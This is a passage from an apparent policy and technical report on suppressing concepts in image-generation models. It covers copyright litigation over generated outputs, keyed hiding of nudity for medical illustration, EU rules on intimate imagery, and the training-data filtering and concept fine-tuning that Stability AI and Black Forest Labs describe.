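Suppression does help against claims about outputs. Getty says that it dropped its output claim because Stability agreed to block the prompts in question, though Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* casts doubt on whether this was the main reason. In the Suno case, the court relied partly on how simple the prompts were. More of the responsibility might fall on a user who, unlike GEMA, spends hours searching for an input that recovers a suppressed concept. The division of responsibility is still unsettled. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Californian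 judge was inclined to let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. argue that the image service Midjourney encouraged infringement.

Releasing the weights can also change the legal outcome. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability's weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them, because the web version runs on servers abroad. If Getty wins its appeal, presumably only the download would infringe in this way.

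### Medical nudity and other lawful material

Hiding is best suited to material that is lawful but restricted. Anatomy teachers and medical illustrators have good reasons to generate nude figures, and an anatomical drawing does little harm if a member of the public obtains it. A developer who only wants such pictures off by default can accept hiding that a determined adult could undo, even if the model's weights are released.

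A hospital's key has to restore clinical pictures while sexual ones stay suppressed. Nobody has shown a key that does this, and Bui and colleagues hid nudity as a single concept. A hospital with a general key for nudity could also generate sexual images of real people, which raises the consent and legal problems described above. On a server, the developer can add a classifier that checks every picture before the user sees it. For offline use, a separate model trained only for medical illustration may be safer than a general model with a key.

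The EU ban allows ordinary work on clinical photographs. Cuatrecasas explains that altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. Correcting the colours in a photograph of a surgical scar should therefore be permitted.

### What developers say they do

Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. According to its model card, the company trained the model from scratch after removing web pictures that a classifier had scored above 0.1 for explicit content, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a low threshold also removes many harmless pictures. When Stability released version 2.1 two weeks later, it explained that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the data, and that it had continued training with a looser threshold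 of 0.98. Filtering, like erasure, can evidently affect more than the content it targets.

Stability's model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 describes filtered training data and other safeguards, but says they don't guarantee the removal of all harmful content. Stability asks developers who build on the model to add their own protections.

Black Forest Labs describes something closer to erasure in its model card for the open version of FLUX.1 Kontext. The company says it filtered several categories of explicit content out of the initial training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse material from later training data. To prevent abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, it then ran several rounds of targeted fine-tuning to inhibit "certain behaviors and concepts". The card doesn't name a published erasure method or give recovery rates, so outsiders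 can't compare the result with ESD or STEREO. The company also supplies output filters, and its licence requires users to filter or review what they generate.

Neither company describes a key that restores suppressed content. No developer is publicly known to ship an image model with keyed hiding, perhaps because hosted services already control access through accounts.
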